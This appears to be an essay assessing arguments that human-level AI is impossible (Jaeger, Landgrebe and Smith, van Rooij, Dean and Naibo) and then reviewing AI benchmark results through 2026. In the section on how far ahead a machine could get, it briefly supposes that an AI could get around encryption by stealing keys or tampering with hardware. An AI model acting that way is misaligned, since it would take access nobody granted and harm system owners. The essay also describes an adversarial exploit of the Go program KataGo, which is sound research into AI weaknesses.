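A programmer might have a computer measure the engine's speed, compare it with the target, work out how far to turn the valve, turn it, and repeat. The governor doesn't follow these steps, and no part of it stores a number for the speed. The arms and the engine constantly affect each other, so the natural way to describe them is with equations for how quickly each changes. The psychologist Tonneau summarises van Gelder's proposal as the view that cognition is more like this kind of system, with no internal representations, than like a digital computer.

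Equations of this sort describe some human behaviour very well. If you wag your two index fingers alternately and gradually speed up, at some point they will start moving together. Scott Kelso and his colleagues described this with a single equation for how far one finger's cycle lags behind the other's. The equation also predicts that when you slow down again, your fingers will keep moving together even below the speed at which they switched, and they do.

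Van Gelder wanted the governor to do for his view what the Turing machine had done for computationalism, but Eliasmith (1997) argued in *Computational and dynamical models of mind* that it can't fill that role. One reason to agree is that a universal machine can carry out any algorithm, while a governor only regulates an engine. Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, thought a full account of cognition would need both computation and dynamics. She wanted to know how structures that process information can arise in a system that is always changing.

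Van Gelder's view is a bigger problem for computationalism than for the claim that machines can match people's performance. A computer can solve the governor's equations in very small time steps. With a speed sensor and a motor on the valve, it could also keep a real engine's speed steady.

### Uses that nobody can list

Simulating a governor is easy because engineers know in advance which quantities matter. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that nobody can know this about a living thing, because organisms keep finding new uses for whatever is around them. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store bottles of wine in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

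1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on the goals and abilities of whoever uses it, and these keep changing.
2. Nobody can deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell you that it will crack coconuts.
3. An algorithm can only draw conclusions from the categories and rules it starts with.
4. So an algorithm can't discover a truly new use for anything. General intelligence requires such discoveries, so no algorithm has it.

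Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out how to open the coconut from the facts that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that coconuts can break, and that hitting breakable things against hard corners breaks them. They wouldn't count this as a discovery, because the answer was already implicit in those facts. But a person who had never seen it done would presumably reason from much the same facts, so by that standard the person wouldn't have discovered anything either.

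The fact that nobody can list the uses also doesn't mean that no algorithm can find them. Nobody can write out all the whole numbers, but a short program will reach any one of them if it runs long enough. Levin's search finds programs that nobody has thought of, as long as it has a test. For a robot trying to open a coconut in a garage, there is a clear test, which is whether the coconut is open.

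Roli and colleagues have a better argument about tasks that take several steps. A robot that bumps into the engine block might learn that the block is hard and sharp, but it is unclear how the robot would know that this will be useful and that "move to the left" won't. If no single step looks like progress, they say, the robot can reach the goal only by luck. This is a real difficulty, but it is another case of the combinatorial explosion, and experience can make such searches much shorter, as it did for Schmidhuber's solver.

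Roli and colleagues also claim that the inputs to an AI system entirely determine its outputs, so none of its actions comes from the history of its own organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, are gigabytes of that kind of history. This is a fair answer if history just means memory, but Roli and colleagues also have in mind how an organism builds and repairs itself. They think only something that does this can have goals of its own.

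They admit that experiments may be unable to distinguish a true agent from a sophisticated algorithm imitating one, and that their argument might then have no practical importance. They reply that their account explains organisms better. Perhaps it does, but if no test could tell a machine from a resourceful person, the machine would be as good as the person at finding uses for engine blocks.

### Small worlds and large worlds

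Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, takes the argument about goals further by saying that an algorithm exists in a small world made up of its code, its data and the computer it runs on. Every problem in that world has a definite starting point, target and set of steps to try. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, often ambiguous and sometimes misleading. They have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it.

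Jaeger argues that no algorithm can decide, in general, which facts are relevant. It would have to search a well-defined set of possibilities, but it couldn't define that set without already knowing which facts are relevant. The argument is close to Dreyfus's regress of rules and has the same weakness, because a network can learn what is relevant.

Jaeger thinks organisms avoid the regress because they are alive. A cell has to keep making its own parts or it will die, so some things matter to it. Even a bacterium distinguishes food from poison and swims towards the food. But Jaeger says himself that it does this with evolved mechanisms. Selection shaped them by trial and error, and training shapes a network's sense of relevance in a roughly similar way. The bacterium does act for its own sake, as Jaeger says, and the network doesn't. It is less clear why this should make anything better at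 spotting what is relevant, since an accountant can tell which of a client's papers matter even though she doesn't owe the tax herself.

Jaeger accepts that algorithms beat people at many well-defined tasks, including chess, scheduling and long proofs. He thinks they can't compete with people when the problem is vague, the information is misleading, or someone has to choose the goal. He made a similar argument in July 2026 on the Brain Inspired podcast, in *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), where he discussed the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. His claim is partly about performance, so it can be tested. Language models often make good sense of vague requests, which suggests that the limit isn't quite where he placed it in 2023, though choosing what to work on is a harder test than understanding a request.

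### Ergodicity and a losing bet

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, try to prove the stronger claim that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Their proof depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic with respect to some quantity if the average of that quantity over one long run is the same as its average across many separate runs. In an idealised bottle of still water, each molecule spends, over a long enough time, the same share of its time in every part of the bottle, so following one molecule for that long gives the same averages as a snapshot of all of them.

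Their example of a process that isn't ergodic is a gamble described by Ole Peters. In every round, a player's money is equally likely to grow to 1.5 times what it was or to shrink to 0.6 times. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the mean across all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win followed by a loss leaves her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had. If everyone starts with $1:

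| Rounds | Mean across all players | Typical player |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.63 | 59 cents |
| 50 | $11.47 | 7 cents |
| 100 | $131.50 | half a cent |

After 100 rounds the mean has grown about 131-fold, while the typical player has kept about 0.5 per cent of her money. Only about 14 players in a hundred come out ahead, and about one in a hundred does better than the mean, but that one can win an enormous amount. The mean is therefore a very poor prediction of what will happen to any one player's dollar.

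### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture with explicit equations. In a complex system the parts depend on one another, the effects of any one part vary with the context, energy keeps flowing through, and even the range of possible states changes over time. They count every organism as a complex system. Their argument goes like this:

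1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Without an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing will reproduce its behaviour.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a human body in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can write down equations for the whole behaviour of such a system.
4. Nobody can train a good enough model either. A model's error rate on past examples is a reliable guide to its future error rate only if past and future cases come from the same distribution (the same kinds of case in the same proportions).
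5. People and their surroundings are not ergodic, so future cases never come from the same distribution as past ones.
6. So no machine will ever have general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith's own gamble is a problem for step 5, because it isn't ergodic and yet the table above describes it almost completely. A player's wealth has no stable average, but someone who watched her for long enough would notice that it always changes by one of the same two factors, about equally often. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. That may be true, but then something besides the lack of ergodicity must make real systems impossible to model.

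A simpler case shows the same thing. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one with two heads and one with two tails. You draw one at random and toss it forever. Across many people who do this, half of all tosses come up heads, but any one person gets only heads or only tails. So the process isn't ergodic, but after the first toss you can predict every later one with certainty.

Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a much stronger claim, that the future keeps differing from the past in ways the past gives no clue about. This is sometimes true. A program trained on a bank's phone calls from 2019 would have received some very unfamiliar ones in 2020. But a change in the distribution means only that the program isn't guaranteed to do well. It might still do well, because most of what callers say, and nearly all of the language they use, stays the same from year to year.

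Landgrebe and Smith also reply to people who cite a theorem about neural networks. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a large enough network can match any continuous function, over a limited range of inputs, as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network. They also object that it applies only to a fixed function, while a person's responses keep changing. This objection is less convincing, because a person whose experiences change her answer to a question may still be following a fixed function that takes her past as an input.

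### Simulating any physical system

In 1985 Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, a claim now usually called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It goes much further than the original Church–Turing thesis, which concerned only what a clerk can work out by rote. Turing's machine doesn't meet Deutsch's standard of perfect simulation for quantum systems, so he described a universal quantum computer that would.

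The brain is a finite physical system governed by the laws of physics. If Deutsch is right, a universal quantum computer could simulate it, so a machine could in principle do what a brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the principle is an unproved conjecture and that physics offers only incomplete models of nature. Anyone who treats the principle as a theorem overstates the case. But it may still be true, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument works only if it is false, or at least useless in practice.

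They think it is useless in practice, because a simulation needs the right equations and the right starting state. For a brain, that would mean the quantum state of about 10^26 interacting particles, together with everything around them that exchanges energy and information with the brain. Nobody could measure all that. This is their best reply, but it concedes a lot, because they say they don't claim that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew its equations and starting state. The obstacle is then a limit on what people can find out, which is much weaker than a mathematical impossibility, such as that of an algorithm that solves the halting problem.

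They also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through an unpredictable world, and couldn't forecast that world. But a person has only one life and can't forecast the world either. If a simulated brain responded to new situations as the original would, it would be just as intelligent.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026) made a different criticism of computationalism in *From Maps to Metabolism*, published in November. They argue that computation is a description, like a map, and that nothing physical settles which description of a brain is right, so someone has to choose where the system ends and which of its states count as the same. They make this objection even to accounts like Piccinini's, which tie computation to the workings of a particular mechanism. In their view, consciousness depends on the physical organisation of a living, metabolising body, though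 they leave open whether people could build something with the right organisation.

If they are right, a perfect simulation of a brain might not be conscious. But their argument, like Searle's, gives no reason to expect machines to be less capable than people, because an accurate simulation could solve the same problems as a brain even if it isn't conscious.

### Does a machine need a model of a person?

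Landgrebe and Smith assume that a machine can match human intelligence only by modelling the system that produces it. Rapaport (2023) attacks this assumption in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to their earlier book. He argues that human abilities cover a wide range, and that an artificial system only has to get within that range, not copy any particular brain. He compares their argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

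Rapaport also thinks they demand a perfection that people don't have. In the book, they say that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. He would instead ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers. Everyone acts on partial models of the world. He argues that people couldn't act at all if they tried to take everything into account, so a machine may need a partial model, not just manage with one.

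Landgrebe and Smith point out that intoxication or illness in part of the brain can upset the whole, and conclude that intelligent behaviour requires the entire system to function. Such cases show that brains are easy to disrupt, but not that every part is necessary for every ability, since people can lose their sight and still do excellent mathematics.

People also face the difficulty of changing surroundings. A doctor's knowledge of patients all comes from past patients, so she can misjudge a new disease. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond suitably to such situations "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. But years of training, a childhood and millions of years of evolution have prepared the doctor. She often copes with a new disease, though nothing guarantees that she will. If she can be intelligent without that guarantee, it is hard to see why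 a machine should need one.

They are also strict materialists, so they believe that some physical process in the brain deals with unpredictable surroundings without a complete model of them. Watt's governor does something similar on a tiny scale, keeping the engine steady when the load changes, without any model of the factory that changes it. A program that keeps checking its results and correcting itself can do the same, so the lack of a complete model of the world does not prove that a program must fail in it.

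They might answer that computers can't learn practical skills because nobody could collect the training data. But a machine can sometimes produce its own data by trying things. Roli and colleagues, who are sceptical of artificial general intelligence, describe how a four-legged robot can learn a fast and stable way of walking by sensing the forces from the ground.

The remaining part of the impossibility claim is a prediction that nobody will ever find good enough models, whether by mathematics or by training. Rapaport complains that Landgrebe and Smith support this prediction mostly by showing that present methods fall short and by citing great physicists who thought a sufficient advance in mathematics was impossible. People before Newton might have said much the same about physics.

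### The dispute over SWE-bench

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that test scores make language models look more capable than they are. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. A model solves a problem if its fix passes the project's own tests. The best models scored about 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version that people had checked.

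In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. It had examined 138 tasks that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them (about 82). It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which strongly suggests that the models had been trained on them.

A model that remembers the answers scores higher than it should, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores. Landgrebe and Smith reasonably treat both problems as reasons to distrust the scores, but only the first supports their view that the models are less capable than they seem.

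They also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer set designed to keep the answers out of training data. When it came out, leading models scored about 23 per cent, compared with over 70 per cent for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the newer tasks are also longer and harder, so memory doesn't explain the whole gap.

But the 23 per cent is out of date. OpenAI reported that the score had risen to 80.3 per cent, and it then judged about 30 per cent of the tasks to be broken. If both figures apply to the same tasks, then out of every 1,000, the model passed 803, and 300 were broken. Even if it passed all the broken tasks, it must have passed 503 of the 700 sound ones, or about 72 per cent. Some answers may have leaked into training data after the set came out, so the higher score doesn't prove that the models got that much better at programming. But it leaves very little of the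 contrast that Landgrebe and Smith relied on.

Landgrebe and Smith say that bad tests don't prove their thesis, since a flawed test can't show that what it was meant to measure is absent. They describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. But they predict that machines will fail on sequences of words and symbols absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since nearly every long question people type is a new sequence, and language models answer many of them well. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean new kinds of situations, which they expect to keep arising in the open-ended world of people and organisms.

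To test that, they want a continual supply of new data from changing surroundings, which nobody could have trained on. The proposal is good if people take the same tests. A machine's score would probably fall when its surroundings changed, but that would mean little unless we knew how far the human score had fallen too.

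## Whether human-level intelligence is too hard to compute, 2011 to 2026

Landgrebe and Smith predicted that nobody would find a good enough model of human intelligence. A more precise objection is that even if some program is as intelligent as a person, running it or finding it would take more time or memory than anyone will ever have. It draws on computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size.

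### A table of every conversation

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains why it isn't enough to ask whether intelligence is computable. People decide that someone they are talking to is conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, at most 10^20 bits by Aaronson's generous estimate. In principle, a table could list every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a particular person would say next in each. A computer with this table could pass Turing's imitation game by looking up its replies. The table is finite, so the task is computable regardless of how human minds work.

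Nobody could build the table, though, because it would have something like 10^(10^20) entries, and cosmological arguments limit any observable process to about 10^122 bits. Even a very short conversation would need too large a table. An interrogator typing 100 characters, using only the 26 letters and the space, could send any of 27^100 messages, or about 10^143.

Penrose had noticed this difficulty with his claim that computers can't match mathematicians. He answered that a computer could give the right answers by chance, without understanding them, but that this was extremely unlikely. Aaronson objects that this answer gives up the search for a task that people can do and computers can't, and returns to the question of what happens inside the machine. He suggests that Penrose would do better to claim that any program able to pass the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the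 length of the conversation, so that no program could be much more efficient than the table.

There is no good evidence for that claim, and the brain seems to be evidence against it, since about 10^11 neurons are enough to hold a conversation. Someone who denies that the brain is a computer can discount this evidence. But the mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a variant to Aaronson, that a compact program might exist but take exponential time to find. This variant is consistent even with the brain being an ordinary computer.

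### P, NP and the worst case

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems that such an algorithm can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions such an algorithm can check. Sudoku on grids of any size is in NP because a completed grid is easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP. So if P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

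For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 10^30. The division into polynomial and exponential is crude, since a method that takes 1.00000001^n steps counts as exponential but would be far quicker in practice than one that takes n^10,000. Aaronson says the division has still matched practical experience often enough for researchers to rely on it.

NP-hardness usually describes a problem's worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast method for an NP-hard problem fails on some cases, but those cases may not be ones anyone wants to solve.

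### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove something close to Kalai's suggestion. They accept computationalism for the sake of argument and allow that all human thinking may be tractable. But they say that building a human-like system by learning from examples of human behaviour is intractable.

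They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, all free of errors. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that chooses behaviour a person might show with a probability of at least

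(number of human-like behaviours) / (number of possible behaviours) + ε(n).

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, n is the length of a situation's description, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink faster than some power of 1/n. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, only one of them human-like, and n is 10,000. With a margin of 1/n, the program has to be right only 50.01 per cent of the time. The engineer's method also needs only a small chance of finding such a program.

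The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara's work from 2022 shows to be NP-hard. The solver receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that one of these is true:

- Some efficient program of at most a given length always gives the right answer.
- No program of that length does better than guessing by more than a negligible amount.

The problem is to say which. For n = 10,000, the negligible amount could be 1/2^100. The two possibilities are as different as they could be, but no fast method can tell them apart in every case unless NP-hard problems are easy after all. The argument then goes like this:

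1. Suppose that some fast method solves the engineer's problem.
2. Give it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.
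5. This would be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. So no fast method solves the engineer's problem.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof concerns a different problem from the one the engineer has. His reasoning is:

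1. The engineer has to learn from a particular source of examples, namely human behaviour.
2. In step 2 of the proof, the examples can come from any source that a computer can sample in polynomial time.
3. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on some of those other sources.
4. So the proof shows only that no fast method can learn from every such source. Computer scientists have known for decades that some easily computed functions are not learnable.

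He adds that nothing in the mathematics refers to people. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, the same proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. But a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also apply to learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is trivial.

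Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its kind are NP-hard. In SAT, one has to make a set of conditions such as "A or not B or C" all true. If every condition mentions only two letters, the puzzle is easy. Given "A or B", making A false forces B to be true, and one can follow such consequences from condition to condition. Human behaviour has structure too, such as grammar and the rules of chess. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable given this structure, not that the structure makes it learnable.

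His objection seems right, and one can take it further. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program generates human behaviour. If that behaviour is the only pattern to learn, a method that simply prints the program solves the problem very quickly. Nobody knows the program, but in complexity theory a problem is easy if a fast method exists, even if nobody has found it. To get a hardness result, the proof therefore has to cover many possible patterns of behaviour, so it is no longer about people.

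Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and colleagues treat the proof's restriction to sources a computer can sample in polynomial time as important, but that it excludes very little. It still allows "behaviour" generated by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that it contains something equally hard to learn. People can carry out scrambling procedures with pencil and paper, but learning to reproduce the results may become easy if the examples include the working. If the examples leave out a secret key, the task becomes impossible merely because the learner lacks the key. The proof would also have to account for learning methods that favour certain patterns from the start, as the 2012 network did with images.

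Even if the theorem did apply to people, it would imply that existing systems fail the engineer's very low standard of doing slightly better than chance, and van Rooij and colleagues say that they do. But language models routinely give sensible replies to questions, and a random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem allows success in simple situations and that stricter tests expose the failures. Strict tests do find differences between models and people, but they don't find that models perform close to random guessing.

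In a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij qualified the result, saying that the problem is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The qualified claim is easier to defend, because practical learning methods do make assumptions. In later work, van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys that cannot scale. Radboud University reports that they compare AI models to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a successful model as an explanation of human thought, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

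Even a valid version of the theorem would limit only how closely a machine can imitate people. A machine can exceed people at a task by being right where they are wrong, even though this makes it a worse imitation of them. AlphaZero, for example, became better than people at chess without learning from human games.

### Are proofs too hard to find?

In 1956 Gödel asked John von Neumann how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every string takes about 2^n steps, which is too many to carry out when n = 1,000. Gödel saw that if the number of steps grew only in proportion to n or n², machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. His problem is now known to be among the hardest in NP, so a method that fast would show that P = NP.

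The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue from such results that AI won't make mathematics much easier:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics. We can measure its difficulty by how hard it is to decide, for any statement, whether it has a proof.
2. By that measure it is extremely difficult.
3. A problem that difficult is intractable for any computer we can build.
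4. So AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

Their evidence for step 2 is strong. For the usual axioms of mathematics, no algorithm can decide which statements have proofs. An algorithm can decide every statement in a more limited subject, whole numbers with addition but not multiplication. However, in 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed that some of these statements, of length n, take more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a fixed positive number. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take about 10^308 steps.

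The weak point is step 1, because mathematicians don't work on arbitrary statements. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that the questions mathematicians choose might be easier special cases, just as testing whether a number is prime is much easier when the number is one less than a power of 2. They also say it would matter a great deal if computers had settled a famous open question, but in 2024 they knew of no example.

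In 2026, however, Sutherland reported that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the open questions that Dean and Naibo list, compiles in Lean without errors. This doesn't contradict any theorem they cite, and most statements may still be hopeless to prove. But worst-case hardness gave no indication that this statement would be proved while others stayed open, so it is a poor guide to which theorems machines can prove.

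Dean and Naibo had explained earlier successes by saying that the programs used refinements of brute-force search, and that the statements were simple claims that some finite object passes a mechanical check. Neither explanation implies much of a limit on what machines can do. If every refined way of generating and testing candidates counts as brute force, so does the heuristic search that Newell and Simon thought was the basis of intelligence. And "this theorem has a proof" is also such a claim, because a proof is a finite object that a program such as Lean can check. Trying strings in order is hopeless even for a proof of 1,000 symbols, so a program that finds longer proofs must use a much better search method.

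### Hard for people too

Dean and Naibo say that finding proofs is hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for us. Their argument therefore gives people no advantage over computers. Aaronson says more generally that when complexity theorists call a problem intractable, they usually mean that it is at least as hard for people as for computers. Finding the prime factors of a very large number, for example, is a problem in NP with no known fast method for ordinary computers, and people are much worse at it than computers are.

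He considers two ways in which people might still have an advantage. One is that writing great poetry might be hard for reasons unrelated to NP. In that case, no fast algorithm could even recognise great poetry, because if one could, writing it would be an NP problem.

People might also be better at noticing patterns that make a particular problem easy. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. But given this as a SAT puzzle, the standard programs of 2011 try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. This was a real weakness, but a program that counts the pigeons and the holes solves the problem at once. Anyone who relies on such examples therefore has to explain why no efficient program could notice the pattern.

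### How far ahead a machine could get

Computational hardness might still keep machines from getting very far ahead of us. Gwern describes this argument but rejects it. According to the argument, most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, so even the best system can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and gains only slightly more from solving them, which makes the long-term effects small.

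More computing power makes larger problems solvable, but how much larger depends on the method. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern criticises, points out that a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, and that simulating chemistry is still hard. Suppose the computation needed for a simulation grows with the square of the number of atoms. A trillion times more computing power then allows a million times as many atoms. If the computation needed doubles with every atom, the same increase allows only about 40 more atoms. But chemists often avoid the worst cases by accepting an approximate answer.

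Solving a slightly larger problem can also bring a much larger benefit. With about 35 legal moves at each turn, a chess program that examined a billion times as many positions by brute force would look less than six moves further ahead, but this would give it a huge advantage. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that the best program of 2016 would take about 94 per cent of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Programs have also beaten human players at Go, even though the game becomes enormously hard as the board grows.

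Diminishing returns may still allow a large lead in intelligence. Gwern notes that a human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. He thinks each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but people have still remade the planet and gone to the moon.

Complexity probably sets firm limits on some abilities. If factoring is as hard as it seems, no machine running on ordinary computers will factor a well-chosen number with many thousands of digits, however intelligent it is. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on factoring being hard. But Gwern points out that the US National Security Agency gets around encryption without solving the mathematics, for example by stealing keys or tampering with computers during delivery. A machine that couldn't break a code could use the same methods.

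## Machines measured against human performance, 1997 to 2026

We can't predict from complexity theory which tasks machines will do better than people, so someone has to give both the same task and compare the results. People have been doing this with board games for decades.

### Chess and Go

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It examined up to 200 million positions a second. Go was harder for such programs because a typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with 35 in chess. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. It had learned from records of human games and then from playing itself.

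DeepMind's later program AlphaZero started with only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* that it examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 60 million for its opponent, the program Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It could beat Stockfish while examining a thousandth as many positions because it had learned which moves were worth examining.

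Machines now win such contests so reliably that people no longer bother with them, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, but a machine that is better than everyone at ordinary play can still have a weakness that a person can exploit. In 2023 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any person. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, reports that KataGo often overlooks the danger when its opponent is about to capture a ring-shaped group of its stones. A strong amateur who learned to exploit this won 14 games out of 15.

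### Tests meant to be general

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces Chollet's grid puzzles with small interactive games. Players get no instructions. They have to discover by trial what their actions do and what counts as winning, and a system scores more if it needs fewer actions. People can solve all of the games. The foundation's results for the best model at each date were:

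- March 2026: 0.5 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6)
- July 2026: 30.2 per cent (Claude Opus 5)
- September 2026: 62.7 per cent (GPT-6 Astra)

On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that passes observations to the model and sends back its moves. That harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The 62.7 per cent comes from a standard harness that favours no company, so it is better for comparing models. The higher score is still relevant to whether a machine can do the task, since the machine's builders may include whatever software they like. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Because people find the games easy, even a perfect score wouldn't put a machine far ahead of them.

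FrontierMath is much harder. Mathematicians wrote its problems for Epoch AI, a research institute, and every problem has an exact answer that a program can check. Tier 4, the hardest group, resembles research. When it appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, or 42 problems out of 43, and then solved the remaining one, which no AI had solved before. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected the collection after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

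METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
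| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected an assumption in its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The last row of the table is therefore only a lower limit, and METR can't measure how far the newest models exceed it.

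A model that succeeds half the time is much more useful if someone can tell when it has failed. Suppose a project has four stages, and the model completes each one half the time. If nobody notices failures, the project succeeds only once in sixteen attempts. If a test reveals each failure and the model gets up to five independent attempts at each stage, each stage succeeds about 97 per cent of the time, and the project about 88 per cent. Mathematics has an unusually good test of this kind.

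### From old papers to open problems

The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems already knew the answers. Open problems are a stricter test because nobody knows the answers, but the first claims of success were misleading. In November 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), the model had found existing, little-noticed solutions on the internet. Ten days later the company Harmonic announced that its model had solved another Erdős problem, open for more than thirty years. A proof checker accepted the answer, but the model had solved an easy version of the problem, because Erdős had accidentally left out a condition in two of his three papers on it.

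In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

By early September, dozens of Claude agents had also written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that they wrote 13 million lines of code in eleven days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a human effort to write such a proof since 2024 on a five-year grant, compiled the code himself. He said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents were faster than people at a job people already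 knew how to do.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed. According to Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, and mathematicians coordinated the process without contributing as experts. The agents' combined time equals about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent, and Port gives an estimated cost of at least ten million dollars.

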